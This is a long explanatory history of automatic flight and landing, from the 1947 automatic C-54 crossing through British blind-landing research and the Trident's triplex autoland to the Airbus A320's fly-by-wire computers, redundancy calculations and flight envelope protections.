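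The C-54's automatic system also made no provision for other traffic. Hotz attributed much of the airlines' loss on the New York to Washington route to traffic jams in cloud and poor visibility, when air traffic controllers had to space out aircraft whose pilots could not see one another. Controllers had also struggled to reach a particular aircraft by radio when they had an urgent instruction for it. The C-54's stored sequence had no place for such an instruction, so a pilot would have had to take over. He would also have had to do so for a diversion, because the automatic system could land only at airports that had a suitable beam and whose frequencies the crew had preset.

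The press credited the equipment with more than it could do. The Greymouth paper reported that the equipment calculated the speed of head and tail winds and landed the aircraft at a predetermined time. Nothing on Boxer's list measures ground speed, without which a machine could not calculate the wind.

### Crewless bombers and airliners

When Noel-Baker remarked that the engineers had nearly put Wells out of a job, Wells agreed that he seemed to be doing it to himself. Others discussed what the flight meant for war. An American officer in England told reporters that air forces could now send bombers to their targets without pilots. A "military air expert" suggested that the device might matter as much as the atom bomb, because it made any city in the world vulnerable.

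An Air Force spokesman in New York disagreed because the aircraft needed a radio signal to find its destination, and an enemy city would not provide one. A drift calculation supports his objection. A bomber that flew its last 1,000 miles on a preset heading would miss by 25 miles if the forecast crosswind was wrong by only 5 mph.

The optimists had some grounds, since the Army Air Forces were already working on several kinds of pilotless aircraft. Radio News' *Radio Controlled Flight* (1947) described a research programme that had begun with radio-controlled target planes for gunners and had grown to include guided missiles and fully automatic flight. A target plane needed a crew to control it from a second aircraft, flying at a safe distance behind. Herbert stressed that the automatic C-54 needed no remote operator, but it did rely on transmitters along the way. Long-range missiles later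 needed neither operators nor transmitters because they used inertial navigation, in which a vehicle measures its own accelerations and calculates its position from them.

The same expert thought that crewless aircraft might be possible in civil flying and "could change the whole economics of commercial flying". That was a reasonable guess about wages, but the crossing saved no money, because it took nearly twice the usual crew, two ships and a lorry to deliver one aircraft.

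### What became of the equipment

The Air Force already had a cheaper way to fly in bad weather, with pilots at the controls. The All-Weather Flying Center ran its own airline of C-54s on a 375-mile route between Wilmington and Andrews Field, outside Washington, carrying passengers, cargo and military mail. Pilots flew every trip by instruments from take-off to landing, in cloud or simulated bad weather. Time reported that they kept their cockpits hooded so they could not see out. For the landing they relied mainly on ground-controlled approach, in which an operator watches the aircraft on radar and talks the pilot down. The pilot could also check the approach in the cockpit against a Sperry radio beam.

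In 14 months the airline completed 678 of 680 scheduled round trips. Hotz (1947), in *All-weather Flying Center Develops New Operational Aids*, called it probably the centre's outstanding development, although by then it was too routine to be spectacular. His report appeared five weeks after the Atlantic flight and was reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *To November 23, 1947* (1948), but the reprint does not mention the automatic C-54. Hotz noted that the airline's equipment was immediately available to commercial airlines. A commercial airline that wanted to fly on schedule in 1947 could therefore get most of the benefit from ground radar and trained pilots, without automatic landing.

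The project continued for a time. In March 1948 Herbert still described the automatic C-54's long flights in the present tense, and he looked forward to a "'48 model". The Air Force seems never to have made the controller standard equipment on its transports. The aircraft was at Eglin, an air base in Florida, in 1953 and later went to the US Coast Guard, which retired it in 1964. Wells flew in the Berlin Airlift of 1948 and 1949, which supplied the blockaded city, and afterwards became a staff operations officer at the Air Force's missile test centre in Florida.

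Engineers at the US Civil Aeronautics Administration, which regulated civil flying, worked on both navigation and landing. Their *CAA Type II Automatic Flight and Navigation Equipment* stored the route on punched tape. It also received the bearing and distance of a ground station, so an onboard computer could work out how far the aircraft had strayed from a straight course and steer it back. This dealt with the crosswind far better than pointing the nose at a transmitter.

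In *Some Recent Developments in Radio-Controlled Flight and Landing* (1950), Watts and Setzer, two of the administration's engineers, covered progress in automatic approach equipment, ways of investigating its performance, and the extension of the automatic approach to touchdown.

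## Automatic landing in fog and the Trident airliner, 1945 to 1975

Aircraft had landed automatically before the C-54 crossed the Atlantic in 1947. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding* dates the first known success to 23 August 1937, when Captains Carl Crane and George Holloman and a civilian engineer, Raymond Stout, took off from Wright Field in Ohio in a slow Fokker transport. They switched on receivers for five radio beacons around nearby Patterson Field, and the aircraft descended and landed without their help. Early in 1945 a Boeing 247 landed automatically at Defford, a British airfield for radio research, in complete darkness with the airfield blacked out. Roy Easson, who worked on the British programme in the 1950s, describes the Defford landing in *The development of Automatic Landing*.

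The US Army did not follow up Crane's success. The first automatic touchdown with airline passengers aboard came in 1965, and the first in thick fog around the end of the 1960s.

One reason is that the Boeing approached slowly and at a shallow angle, so it could fly straight on to the ground without flaring. An aircraft approaching at 80 mph down a 2-degree slope sinks at about 4 feet per second. A jet at 150 mph on a 3-degree slope sinks at more than 11 feet per second, above the modern landing-gear limit of 10. A jet therefore needed an automatic flare, and better guidance near the ground than any radio beam of 1945 could give. British engineers had both working by 1950, but making the equipment reliable enough for passengers took much longer.

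### What the radio beams could not do

The American beams that guided the Boeing became the basis of the ILS, in which a transmitter called the localiser gives sideways guidance. According to Taylor's *Automatic Blind Landing* (1945), a skilful pilot following the beams on instruments could descend to 200 to 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of touchdown, but had to see the ground to go further. Buildings near the runway reflected the beams and bent the path they marked.

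Taylor was explaining the plans of the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), which the British government formed by combining two research teams at Martlesham Heath in eastern England (Ferrier, 2024, *Blind Faith*). BLEU connected an autopilot to the beams and recorded 100 approaches to Woodbridge, a very wide wartime emergency strip. On average the aircraft was 21 yards to one side of the centre line. Taylor estimated that half the errors would be larger than 16 yards, and he blamed the beam and the autopilot about equally.

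With errors of that size at touchdown, about three landings in ten would have missed an ordinary runway 50 yards wide. Even with a perfect autopilot, errors in the beam alone would have put about one landing in eight off the runway.

Taylor considered giving the pilot a radar picture of the runway instead, but he doubted that any radio wavelength was both short enough for a sharp picture and long enough to get through all weather. He pointed out that a pilot landing blind only combines signals from gyroscopes and radio receivers and moves the controls accordingly, which electrical equipment could also do. He left open whether a "black box" following fixed rules could fully replace the pilot.

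### From 200 feet to the runway

BLEU kept the ILS for the approach and added new guidance for the last part. To measure sideways error, engineers laid a cable along each side of the runway and passed a current through both. The two magnetic fields were equally strong on the centre line, so a receiver in the aircraft could measure the aircraft's distance from the line regardless of nearby buildings. Easson believes these leader cables were based on a First World War system for guiding ships.

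To measure height, BLEU developed a radio altimeter, which reflected radio waves off the ground and could detect differences of 2 feet. An ordinary altimeter works from air pressure, responds late, and gives a false reading if the pilot has set the wrong pressure for the airfield.

The C-1 autopilot from wartime bombers could apply only about one degree of aileron for each degree of bank, which was too little at approach speed. BLEU replaced it with a rate-based Smiths autopilot that could make stronger corrections.

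The flare followed a simple rule, in which the rate of descent falls in proportion to the height. Taylor found that the best results came from dividing the height by about 4.5 seconds. Pilots landing by eye used about 1.5 seconds, which means they began the flare lower and pulled up more sharply. If an aircraft followed the rule exactly it would never quite land, because the descent would slow towards zero. Designers avoid this by aiming the curve a few feet below the runway. For an approach at 10 feet per second and a touchdown at 2, the rule becomes:

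rate of descent = (height + 9 feet) ÷ 4.5 seconds

The flare begins at 36 feet. At 18 feet the aircraft is descending at 6 feet per second, and it touches down about 7 seconds after the flare begins. The autothrottle holds the speed steady on the approach, then closes the throttles on the way down.

The last step is kicking off drift. In a crosswind of 15 knots, an aircraft approaching at 130 knots has to point about 7 degrees into the wind to follow the runway's centre line. Its wheels would meet the runway at an angle if it landed like that, so just before touchdown the autopilot uses the rudder to swing the nose into line, as a pilot would with the pedals.

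Easson gives 3 July 1950 as the accepted date for the first demonstration of the whole system, in a small de Havilland Devon. BLEU then gave other work priority until 1954, when the Royal Air Force asked for automatic landing on its nuclear bombers. A former BLEU test pilot writes in *The night London Airport was mine* that in an attack the bombers would have had to disperse to other airfields, whatever the weather. Development moved to the Varsity and the Canberra jet. In 1956 a Canberra returning from tests crashed after an engine failure, killing its pilot, Les Coe, and the scientist in charge of the project, Joe Birkle.

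Easson flew most of the later Canberra tests. Initially the jet tended to land nose wheel first, but in August 1958 he wrote "hands and feet off" in his logbook. By October BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings.

The Royal Air Force accepted the system for its Vulcan bombers in 1961 and laid leader cables at about ten airfields, but seems to have hardly used it. Easson repeats a retired airman's story in the discussion under his account. The airman sat in a Vulcan at an air show and asked his guide, a serving Vulcan pilot, about the automatic-landing switches, but the pilot did not know what they were for. By then submarines had taken over the nuclear role. Leader cables were impractical at many civil airports, and better ILS aerials made them unnecessary in the early 1960s.

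### One fatal accident in ten million landings

In *Blind Landing*, Charnley (1959) reported that the system landed much more accurately than pilots did in good visibility. He was BLEU's superintendent, so he had an interest in the system's success, but he also named safety and reliability as the outstanding problem for airlines. BLEU's equipment had a single channel, and if it failed in fog just above the runway, the pilot would have had a few seconds to take over with no view of the runway.

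How much a failure matters depends on the visibility, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) divides into categories. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) quotes the ICAO definition of Category II, which covers approaches down to a height of 100 feet and a visibility of 400 metres. The pilot must see the runway by that height or climb away. Category III covers anything worse. Its subdivisions originally covered visibility along the runway down to 200 metres (IIIA), 50 metres (IIIB) and zero (IIIC).

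In 1961 Britain's Air Registration Board, which certified civil aircraft, issued a working paper requiring that the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing be less than one in ten million (Lumsden, *Autoland Development for the VC10*). The usual explanation for the figure is that about one landing in a million then led to a fatal accident, and the Board wanted the automatic system to be ten times safer so that it would add little to the existing risk. Manufacturers accepted the principle. Webber and Page, in *The BAC One-Eleven and All Weather Landing* (1963), told a US government symposium that fog landings would not succeed if they lowered safety standards at all.

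No flight-test programme could prove that an aircraft met the requirement. If a system makes *n* landings without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its accident rate is below 3/*n*. Even if all of BLEU's 2,000 landings had been perfect, they would have ruled out only rates worse than about one in 670. Proving a rate of one in ten million would take 30 million landings. Webber and Page therefore proposed to demonstrate safety by analysing every possible fault on paper, and then to lower the weather limits gradually as airlines gained experience.

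A single channel could not meet the requirement. On the pessimistic assumption that any failure in the last 30 seconds would cause a fatal accident, keeping that risk below one in ten million would require equipment that ran for an average of 83,000 hours between failures, or more than nine years without a break. Engineers at the time hoped for something closer to 1,000 hours.

### Three channels against one

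If a channel fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails in a given 30 seconds is:

p = 30 ÷ (1,000 × 3,600) = 1 in 120,000

With three channels, the two good ones outvote a faulty one and keep control of the aircraft. Automatic control is lost only if a second channel fails before touchdown. Any of three pairs could fail, so the chance of this is about 3 × p², where p is the chance that any one channel fails. The Trident used this triplex arrangement, while the VC10, a long-range British jet, used two autopilots, each with a monitor.

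| Arrangement | What ends automatic control in the last 30 seconds | Chance per landing |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Its failure | 1 in 120,000 |
| Two channels that check each other | A failure in either, because nothing shows which is wrong | 1 in 60,000 |
| Three channels that vote (Trident) | Failures in any two | 1 in 4.8 billion |
| Two autopilots, each with a monitor (VC10) | A failure in both pairs | 1 in 3.6 billion |

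An autopilot with two channels is more likely than one with a single channel to stop flying the aircraft, but it is safer in that it disconnects when a fault occurs instead of steering the aircraft into the ground. It suits Category II landings, where the pilot can see enough to take over.

The triplex figure is almost 500 times better than the requirement, but it assumes that all three channels are working when the 30 seconds begin and that they fail independently. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that stops all three at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the chance of losing all three channels that way is p ÷ 100, or one in 12 million. That only just meets the requirement, and it is 400 times more likely than two separate failures. If shared causes account for one failure in fifty, the system does not meet the requirement, and adding a fourth channel would not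 help.

This is why the designers worked so hard to keep the channels apart. McKinlay (1963), in *The Flight Development of a Production Automatic Landing System*, describes the equipment that his company, Smiths, was developing for the Trident and a military freighter. Each of the three pitch channels and three roll channels had its own motor on the control run. If one motor began to push the controls hard over, the other two held it back until the strain tripped a switch that disconnected it. For the flight trials, de Havilland rewired a Comet jet with three separate electrical systems. The College of Aeronautics at Cranfield converted a Varsity, in which the cables of the three power systems ran in separate ducts.

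Only part of the Trident's automatic landing system was triplex. Smiths duplicated the rudder channel because losing it was unlikely to endanger the aircraft, provided it disconnected without a jolt. The company did not design the autothrottle to survive a failure, since a pilot could work the throttles by hand.

The VC10 had two autopilots. In each one, a device compared the main channel with its monitor and disconnected both if they disagreed, and the other autopilot took over. *Fog Landings for Airliners*, a 1963 magazine article in which the journalist and former test pilot Oliver Stewart explained voting, claimed that a duplicated system gave no second chance because it had no majority. That is true of two channels without monitors, but not of the VC10. Howard (1963), in *The Practical Design and Testing of the Automatic Monitoring System in the VC 10*, argued that the monitoring made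 the analysis of faults manageable. The whole system had too many possible combinations of faults to check, but engineers needed to check in detail only the places where one fault could affect both a main channel and its monitor. For example, they gave the main channel and the monitor separate air-pressure probes so that ice, insects or a bird could not block both.

Boeing's engineers were sceptical. Utterstrom and Gannett (1963), in *A Review of the Boeing Lower Weather Minimums Program*, pointed out that the Boeing 707 had four independent generating systems, but one had still lost all electrical power on a passenger flight. They wrote that "a thimble-full of aluminum chips" or a single mechanic could cause such a failure. The aircraft's designer also had no control over the part of the landing system that was on the ground.

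Experience with the VC10 later gave them some support. According to Lumsden, when its first autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the changeover disconnected that one too. In those cases the two failures were not independent, so the calculated probability of one in 3.6 billion did not apply.

The numerical target outlasted the equipment. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a similar objective of less than one accident in ten million flying hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one may occur no more than once in a billion hours.

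### From autoflare to Category III

British European Airways (BEA) ordered the Trident, a three-engined jet, for its short routes from London, and decided in 1958 that the fleet should eventually be able to land in any weather. Like the other airlines, BEA began automatic landings in good visibility.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June 1965 | The Air Registration Board approves the Trident's automatic flare |
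| 10 June 1965 | A Trident from Paris makes the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, at Heathrow |
| 4 November 1966 | A Trident lands at Heathrow in Category IIIB fog |
| February 1968 | The Trident gains approval for automatic landing in Category II |
| December 1968 | The French Caravelle gains Category III approval, according to the date most often given |
| May 1972 | The Trident gains approval for Category IIIA |
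| 1975 | The Trident gains approval for Category IIIB |

The landing of June 1965 was only partly automatic. The autopilot controlled pitch through the flare to touchdown, while a pilot kept the aircraft in line with the runway by hand. The Board's annual report, summarised in *Ear‐to‐ground* (1966), nevertheless called the Trident the first aircraft to use automatic control to touchdown with fare-paying passengers.

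The date of the 1966 landing comes from *Trident Autoland*, on a pilots' forum, and MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* gives the same date. Some accounts describe a passenger landing in similar fog two years earlier, but this is hard to believe because the Board had not yet approved even the automatic flare. The 1966 flight was probably a trial too, since BEA could not land passengers in such conditions until the 1970s.

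Sources disagree more about when the Caravelle was approved. Contributors to the forum date its Category III approval to February 1967 or November 1968, and Easson places it a few months after the Trident's approval for Category II. Some of the disagreement probably comes from confusing certification of the aircraft with permission for an airline to use it. The French airline Air Inter landed a Caravelle from Lyon at Paris in Category IIIA fog on 9 January 1969, with passengers aboard. The French were therefore ahead of BEA in using automatic equipment in fog, though one contributor says the first approval let the autopilot control the Caravelle's height only down to 50 feet, leaving the flare to the pilot.

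Engineers generally assumed that the wind would change by about 4 knots for each 100 feet of height, but Kramer (1963), in *Category II Operation*, reported changes of 30 knots per 100 feet on at least three automatic landings during the Caravelle trials at Toulouse. One of these changes came during the flare and caused an extremely hard landing. A sudden 12-knot change in crosswind carried an aircraft with the standard autopilot 165 feet to one side, and the engineers designed a new control rule that cut this to 13 feet. Kramer concluded that nobody could settle the design of a zero-visibility system without extensive airline experience.

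Lockheed built automatic landing into the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that entered service in 1972. On 25 May that year, the test pilots Anthony LeVier and Charles Hall flew one from Palmdale, California, to Dulles airport outside Washington with the automatic system engaged from the take-off run to the landing. The flight took a little over four hours and carried 115 people, including reporters. A C-54 had made a similar demonstration in 1947, but the TriStar was a production airliner with redundant channels.

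### Who needed it enough to pay

BEA had the best reason to buy automatic landing, because fog could close Heathrow, its main base, for days. In the same discussion as Easson, a fitter who worked on the Tridents recalls that each gyroscope cost £3,000, enough then to buy a small house. Once the equipment became reliable, it prevented many diversions to other airports, where engineers had to fetch the aircraft. Passengers who landed at Heathrow in fog could still find the roads at a standstill.

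The case for automatic landing was weaker for other airlines. Webber and Page estimated that the equipment would add 3 or 4 per cent to the price of a long-range jet but up to 9 or 10 per cent to that of a short-range one. The short-range aircraft would make more landings, and its passengers could more easily go by car if they expected delays. But nobody could predict the savings well, because they depended on how many more people would fly if flights were punctual. The manufacturer of the One-Eleven therefore offered it with a range of systems, from a single autopilot to full automatic landing.

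Kramer doubted that American airlines could justify the British approach. Utterstrom and Gannett asked how much weight, maintenance and expense an airline should accept to get the risk below one in a million. Boeing planned for Category II first. Easson writes that the US aviation agency came to support full automation after testing BLEU's system in a DC-7 from 1961, but the agency did not have to pay for the airlines' equipment.

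British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) had less need of automatic landing because it flew the VC10 to Africa, Asia and North America, where fog delayed it less often. The aircraft gained Category II certification in 1969, but its autopilots kept disconnecting when nothing was wrong, and engineers took a long time to find out whether each repair had worked. Lumsden reports that the airline, by then part of British Airways, dropped automatic landing on the VC10 in 1973. Tridents had similar false disconnections, which engineers cured by allowing a little slack in the switches that compared the motors.

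Another contributor to *The development of Automatic Landing* blames the VC10's two-autopilot design and the crews' lack of practice. The design alone is a poor explanation, because Concorde used an improved version of it. By 1980 the Trident had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service, against 3,500 for the VC10. This heavier use gave BEA more chances to find the system's faults and avoid diversions.

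Airports also had to pay for Category III runways, which need an accurate ILS, special lighting, reserve power and instruments to measure visibility. Aircraft using these runways must be spaced further apart, because one on or near the runway can reflect the localiser beam and give the next one false guidance. In an address reported in *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), BLEU's superintendent, O. B. St. John, warned that the larger airliners about to enter service might make the interference worse. He hoped to reduce the effect by combining the beam with inertial measurements made in the aircraft. In December 2006 dense fog cut Heathrow's landings from about 60 an hour to 30, even though most of the aircraft using it could land automatically.

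### What the crew does, and how often

Automatic landing changes the pilots' work. They choose the approach, check that enough channels are working, and watch the instruments for any departure from the path. If a channel fails early in a Category III approach, they may have to accept a higher weather limit or climb away. Close to the ground, a system with three good channels can lose one and still finish the landing.

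McKinlay writes that on test flights one pilot looked ahead, ready to take over, while an observer watched the equipment and called out heights. The disconnect button needed a firm push while the autopilot was engaged and moved easily once it was off, so a pilot could feel whether the autopilot was on. A push of about 40 pounds on the control column also disconnected the autopilot. BOAC asked its pilots to practise automatic landings in good weather, and some lost confidence in the system when it behaved erratically. Airlines still make automatic landings in clear weather to keep the crew and the equipment qualified.

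Pilots commonly estimate that about one airline landing in a hundred is automatic today, but this is a rule of thumb. In the physics forum thread *How often do airliners use autoland?*, russ_watters asked for statistics after failing to find any. An engineer who had worked on automatic landing for two airliners and for the cargo airline FedEx replied that the answer was complicated.

Most landings take place in weather that pilots can handle by eye, and some of the hardest are in gusty crosswinds beyond the automatic system's limits. The Boeing 747-400's crosswind limit for an automatic landing is 25 knots. Airlines can also avoid some of the cost of automatic landing with a head-up display, which projects guidance on to a glass screen in front of the pilot. Alaska Airlines used one in 1989 to land a Boeing 727 by hand in Category III fog.

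## The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire

The automatic landing systems of the 1960s had to keep working through a failure for about the last 30 seconds of a flight. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the flight-control computers have to do so from take-off to touchdown, because no cable or rod connects the pilot's stick to the elevators or ailerons. Airbus accepted this requirement mainly for commercial reasons.

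### Why Airbus went first

Airbus was a consortium of European manufacturers, formed around 1970 with backing from governments that feared falling behind American industry. By the late 1970s it was selling wide-body aircraft but had no competitor to the Boeing 737. Airlines that already flew 737s had trained crews and spare parts for them, so they would have had little reason to switch to a European copy.

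Roger Béteille, a former Airbus president, later called adopting fly-by-wire one of the hardest decisions he had made. According to FlightGlobal, he thought Airbus had to be "first with new technologies" or it could not expect to be in the market.

Fly-by-wire saved weight, and so fuel, by removing cables, pulleys and rods. Computers could also make aircraft of different sizes respond to the pilot in the same way, so a pilot trained on one airliner in the fly-by-wire family Airbus was planning could move to another after a short course. The safety argument was flight envelope protection, the limits that stop a pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. However, Flight International's first technical article on the A320 began with weight and maintenance costs and covered the protections much later in the article.

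Some people at Airbus wanted to build a long-range aircraft next. According to Airbus's company history, Béteille argued for the small one because mistakes on it would be cheaper to correct and experience would build up faster. A short-range aircraft makes several flights a day and sells in larger numbers.

Air France announced in June 1981 that it intended to buy 25 A320s, with an option on 25 more. The partners then spent almost three years, during a recession, negotiating over funding and the division of work. They launched the programme in March 1984 with more than 80 firm orders from five customers.

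Boeing considered fly-by-wire for a small airliner, the 7J7, which it proposed in the mid-1980s. The 7J7 was planned to enter service in 1992 with unducted fan engines, but the engines had problems that their manufacturers never solved. Boeing also had a stronger reason than Airbus to avoid a new control system, because it would have made new 737s less like the ones its customers already flew. It kept mechanical controls on the 737, which continued to sell well, and introduced fly-by-wire on the much larger 777, seven years after the A320.

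### From Concorde to the A320

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that first flew in 1969, already had electrical signalling to all its control surfaces. Its analogue computers represented quantities as voltages, and their wiring fixed the calculations they performed. A digital computer runs software, so engineers can write much more elaborate control laws and change them later. NASA had flown a fighter with digital fly-by-wire in 1972, but it carried no passengers and its pilot could eject.

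The French company Aérospatiale, which designed Concorde's controls, also designed the A320's. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001), by the company's engineers Briere, Favre and Traverse, describes how it introduced fly-by-wire in stages. Concorde's computers moved each control surface in direct proportion to the movement of the pilot's stick, and a mechanical backup covered all three axes. Test flights on a Concorde and an A300 between 1978 and 1983 added the sidestick and the first control laws.

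The A310 of the early 1980s then brought digital computers into airline service, but only for the slats, flaps and spoilers. Slats and flaps extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed, and spoilers are panels that rise from its upper surface to reduce lift. The computers had to meet strict safety requirements because a spoiler or flap that moved by itself could be dangerous. If the computers stopped working, the crew had a heavier workload but could still land.

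From 1983 Airbus used an A300 as a test aircraft for the A320. The left-hand seat had a sidestick connected to the new computers, and the right-hand seat kept a conventional control wheel with mechanical linkages. At the Farnborough air show in 1986, this aircraft astonished Flight International's technical editor by flying a climbing spiral at 300 feet and only 95 knots, with its nose 30 degrees up and 25 degrees of bank. *Airbus A320 Side Stick and Fly By Wire* (1986), a conference paper presented that October, illustrated the protections with results from the same aircraft.

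Pilots also tried out the control laws in a simulator from 1984, and in 1986 three more simulators began running with the real computers. One of them could be connected to an "iron bird", a full-scale replica of the hydraulic and electrical systems. Existing regulations did not cover an aircraft like the A320, so the authorities wrote special conditions for the sidestick, the protections, lightning and several other subjects. The A320 first flew on 22 February 1987 and was certified a year later.

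### Five computers for pitch and roll

The A320's sidestick is a short spring-loaded lever beside each pilot's outer armrest. Moving it forwards or back commands a load factor, the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight (1 g in level flight, more in a pull-up). Moving it sideways commands a roll rate of up to 15 degrees per second. When the pilot releases the stick, the computers hold 1 g and zero roll rate, so in calm air the aircraft stays on its path. The computers also trim the tailplane automatically.

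In the engineers' account, the A320's computers act as the inner loop of an autopilot and the pilot as the outer loop. FlightGlobal instead describes the pilot's inputs as reaching the control surfaces unaltered while the aircraft is well inside its limits, which may be how flying it feels.

Five computers of two kinds control pitch and roll. Two more, which belong to the autopilot system, control the rudder.

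| | Elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) | Spoiler and elevator computer (SEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 3 |
| Manufacturer | Thomson-CSF | SFENA with Aérospatiale |
| Microprocessor | 68010 | 80186 |
| Control laws | All, including the protections | Simpler laws, without the full protections |
| Separately written software | One program for command, one for monitoring | One program for command, one for monitoring |

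Each computer consists of two computers side by side. The command channel calculates the order for a control surface, and the monitoring channel makes its own calculation with different software. If the two results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer off and the next one in order of priority takes over. The VC10 also paired a main channel with a monitor, whereas the Trident used a vote among three channels. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris trace the Airbus design to the autopilot computers of Concorde and earlier Airbus types in their 2006 paper *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*.

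The threshold was a compromise, because a tight one would have disconnected healthy computers, as often happened on the VC10, and a loose one would have let small errors through to the elevators. The engineers estimated how the largest undetectable error would affect the handling and the structure, and set the values accordingly.

One working computer is enough to fly the aircraft safely. But five identical computers might not meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because a single cause could stop them all, as with the Trident's three channels.

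The two kinds of computer therefore come from different teams and have different processors and specifications. The designers also put the computers in three places in the fuselage and ran the wiring by separate routes, some under the floor and some overhead, so that a burst engine could not cut everything.

The expense was justified on at least one A320 flight, when the air conditioning failed and the heat stopped both ELACs. They came from a batch containing a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. The SECs did not use that component and remained available.

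A more worrying problem appeared in 2025. After an incident on a JetBlue flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, the European regulator ordered airlines to fit a different version of the ELAC before further flight. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) describes the danger as uncommanded elevator movements large enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The monitoring channel is meant to stop wrong commands, because a spare computer doesn't help if one gets through.

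If all the computers fail, the crew can still move the rudder with the pedals and the adjustable tailplane with a trim wheel, both through mechanical links. The tailplane raises or lowers the nose, and the rudder gives some control of roll because swinging the nose to one side also tips the wings. This works only because Airbus kept the airframe stable enough to fly without artificial help. The engineers had considered moving the centre of gravity further back, which reduces both drag and stability, but found no significant gain beyond a certain point. Airbus (2004) described the backup as a last resort that it did not count towards meeting certification requirements.

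The backup replaces the computers but still needs hydraulic pressure to move the surfaces. The aircraft has three hydraulic systems, and any one of them is enough. On 4 August 2026 an Air India A320 cruising at 36,000 feet lost all three for a few seconds. According to the *Preliminary Report* from the AAIB, India's accident investigation bureau, one system dropped out, the other two followed four seconds later, and the first recovery came about five seconds after that. The aircraft rose 372 feet and then fell to 292 feet below its assigned height. Twenty-four people needed medical attention, four of them for serious injuries.

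According to The Standard's *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls during 300 foot drop*, a Reuters report on a preliminary Airbus analysis, the first officer pushed the stick fully forward and got no direct response from the elevators. Investigators have not yet found the cause, which affected three systems that are supposed to fail separately.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

The control laws use measurements of the aircraft's speed, angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), attitude and acceleration from three air data and inertial reference units. The computers rely on a measurement only when independent sources agree on it. As they lose sources, they switch to simpler laws.

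| Law | Typical condition | Effect of the stick | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All systems working, or any single failure | Sets load factor and roll rate | Computers enforce the limits |
| Alternate | Several failures, such as two of the three units lost | Still sets load factor in pitch, but moves the roll surfaces directly | Mostly warnings, as on a conventional aircraft |
| Direct | All three units lost | Moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick | Warnings only |

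A caution message and a single chime alert the crew that the protections have been lost. The pilot can then stall the aircraft, as in any other airliner.

In normal law the limits are:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Load factor | 2.5 g upwards and 1 g downwards with the flaps in; 2 g and zero with them out |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose up, 15 degrees nose down |
| Bank | 65 to 67 degrees |
| Speed | About 6 knots above the normal maximum, after which the computers raise the nose |
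| Angle of attack | Just short of the stall; the exact angle varies with flap setting and speed |

Briere and colleagues give the bank limit as 65 degrees, and FlightGlobal gives it as 67. The limit follows from the maximum load factor of 2.5. In a level turn, the wings must produce lift equal to the weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which reaches 2.5 times the weight at about 66 degrees.

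Most of these limits are far beyond what a passenger would feel. The system also has a smaller range inside them for ordinary flying. For example, the pilot has to hold the stick over to keep a bank steeper than 33 degrees, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees if the pilot lets go. According to Airbus (2005), the aircraft stays in this normal envelope with the stick released and flies at the maximum safe limit with the stick against its stops.

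### Full back stick near the ground

Suppose an A320 is approaching a runway at 135 knots, with its flaps out, when it meets a downburst, a column of air sinking out of a storm. At 200 feet the aircraft is descending at 30 feet per second, about two and a half times the normal rate. Assume that at its present weight it needs at least 112 knots to fly level at the limiting angle of attack. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the most the wings can supply at 135 knots is:

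(135 ÷ 112)² = 1.45 times the weight

The pilot pulls the stick all the way back, commanding 2 g. The wings cannot produce that much lift, so the computers raise the nose to the limiting angle and hold it there. The surplus lift of 0.45 g slows the descent by 14.6 feet per second every second. The aircraft drops 31 feet before the descent stops, after about 2 seconds. It loses perhaps 30 feet more while the nose is rising.

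In a conventional airliner, pulling the column all the way back would take the wing past the stalling angle, so the pilot has to stop short of it, relying on airspeed, feel and a stick shaker that rattles the column as the stall approaches. A cautious pilot who uses half of the available surplus needs 4 seconds and 62 feet to stop the descent. A pilot who pulls too hard stalls, and must lower the nose to recover with less than 200 feet to spare. A very good pilot who held the aircraft right at the point where the stick shaker starts could nearly match the computers, but few would manage it in the first two seconds after being surprised.

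The angle-of-attack protection cannot supply energy. Holding the limiting angle slows the aircraft, and by slowing from 135 to 112 knots it can gain at most about 250 feet. After that, it climbs only if the engines produce enough thrust. The A320 therefore has another function, alpha floor, which sets the engines to full power when the angle of attack gets high. Alpha floor does not work in the last 100 feet before landing, and an engine takes several seconds to reach full power from idle.

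In 1984 Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's head of engineering and a former fighter pilot, invited the journalist David Learmount to stall the A300 test aircraft at a safe height. Learmount set the throttles to idle and let the speed fall. At about 100 knots the nose began to drop, although he was pulling back. With the stick against its stops, the aircraft kept descending and slowing slightly until the engines went to full power by themselves, and then it climbed away. The wing never stalled. Alpha floor is a trigger for adding thrust, though his magazine's account calls it the stalling angle.

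### Limits a pilot can override

Boeing's 777 also has protections against stalling, overspeed and excessive bank. Near each limit the control column or wheel gets heavier, but a pilot who applies enough force can go past it, which an Airbus in normal law does not allow. A FlightGlobal article comparing the two manufacturers quotes Boeing's position that pilots "are the final authority for flying the airplane".

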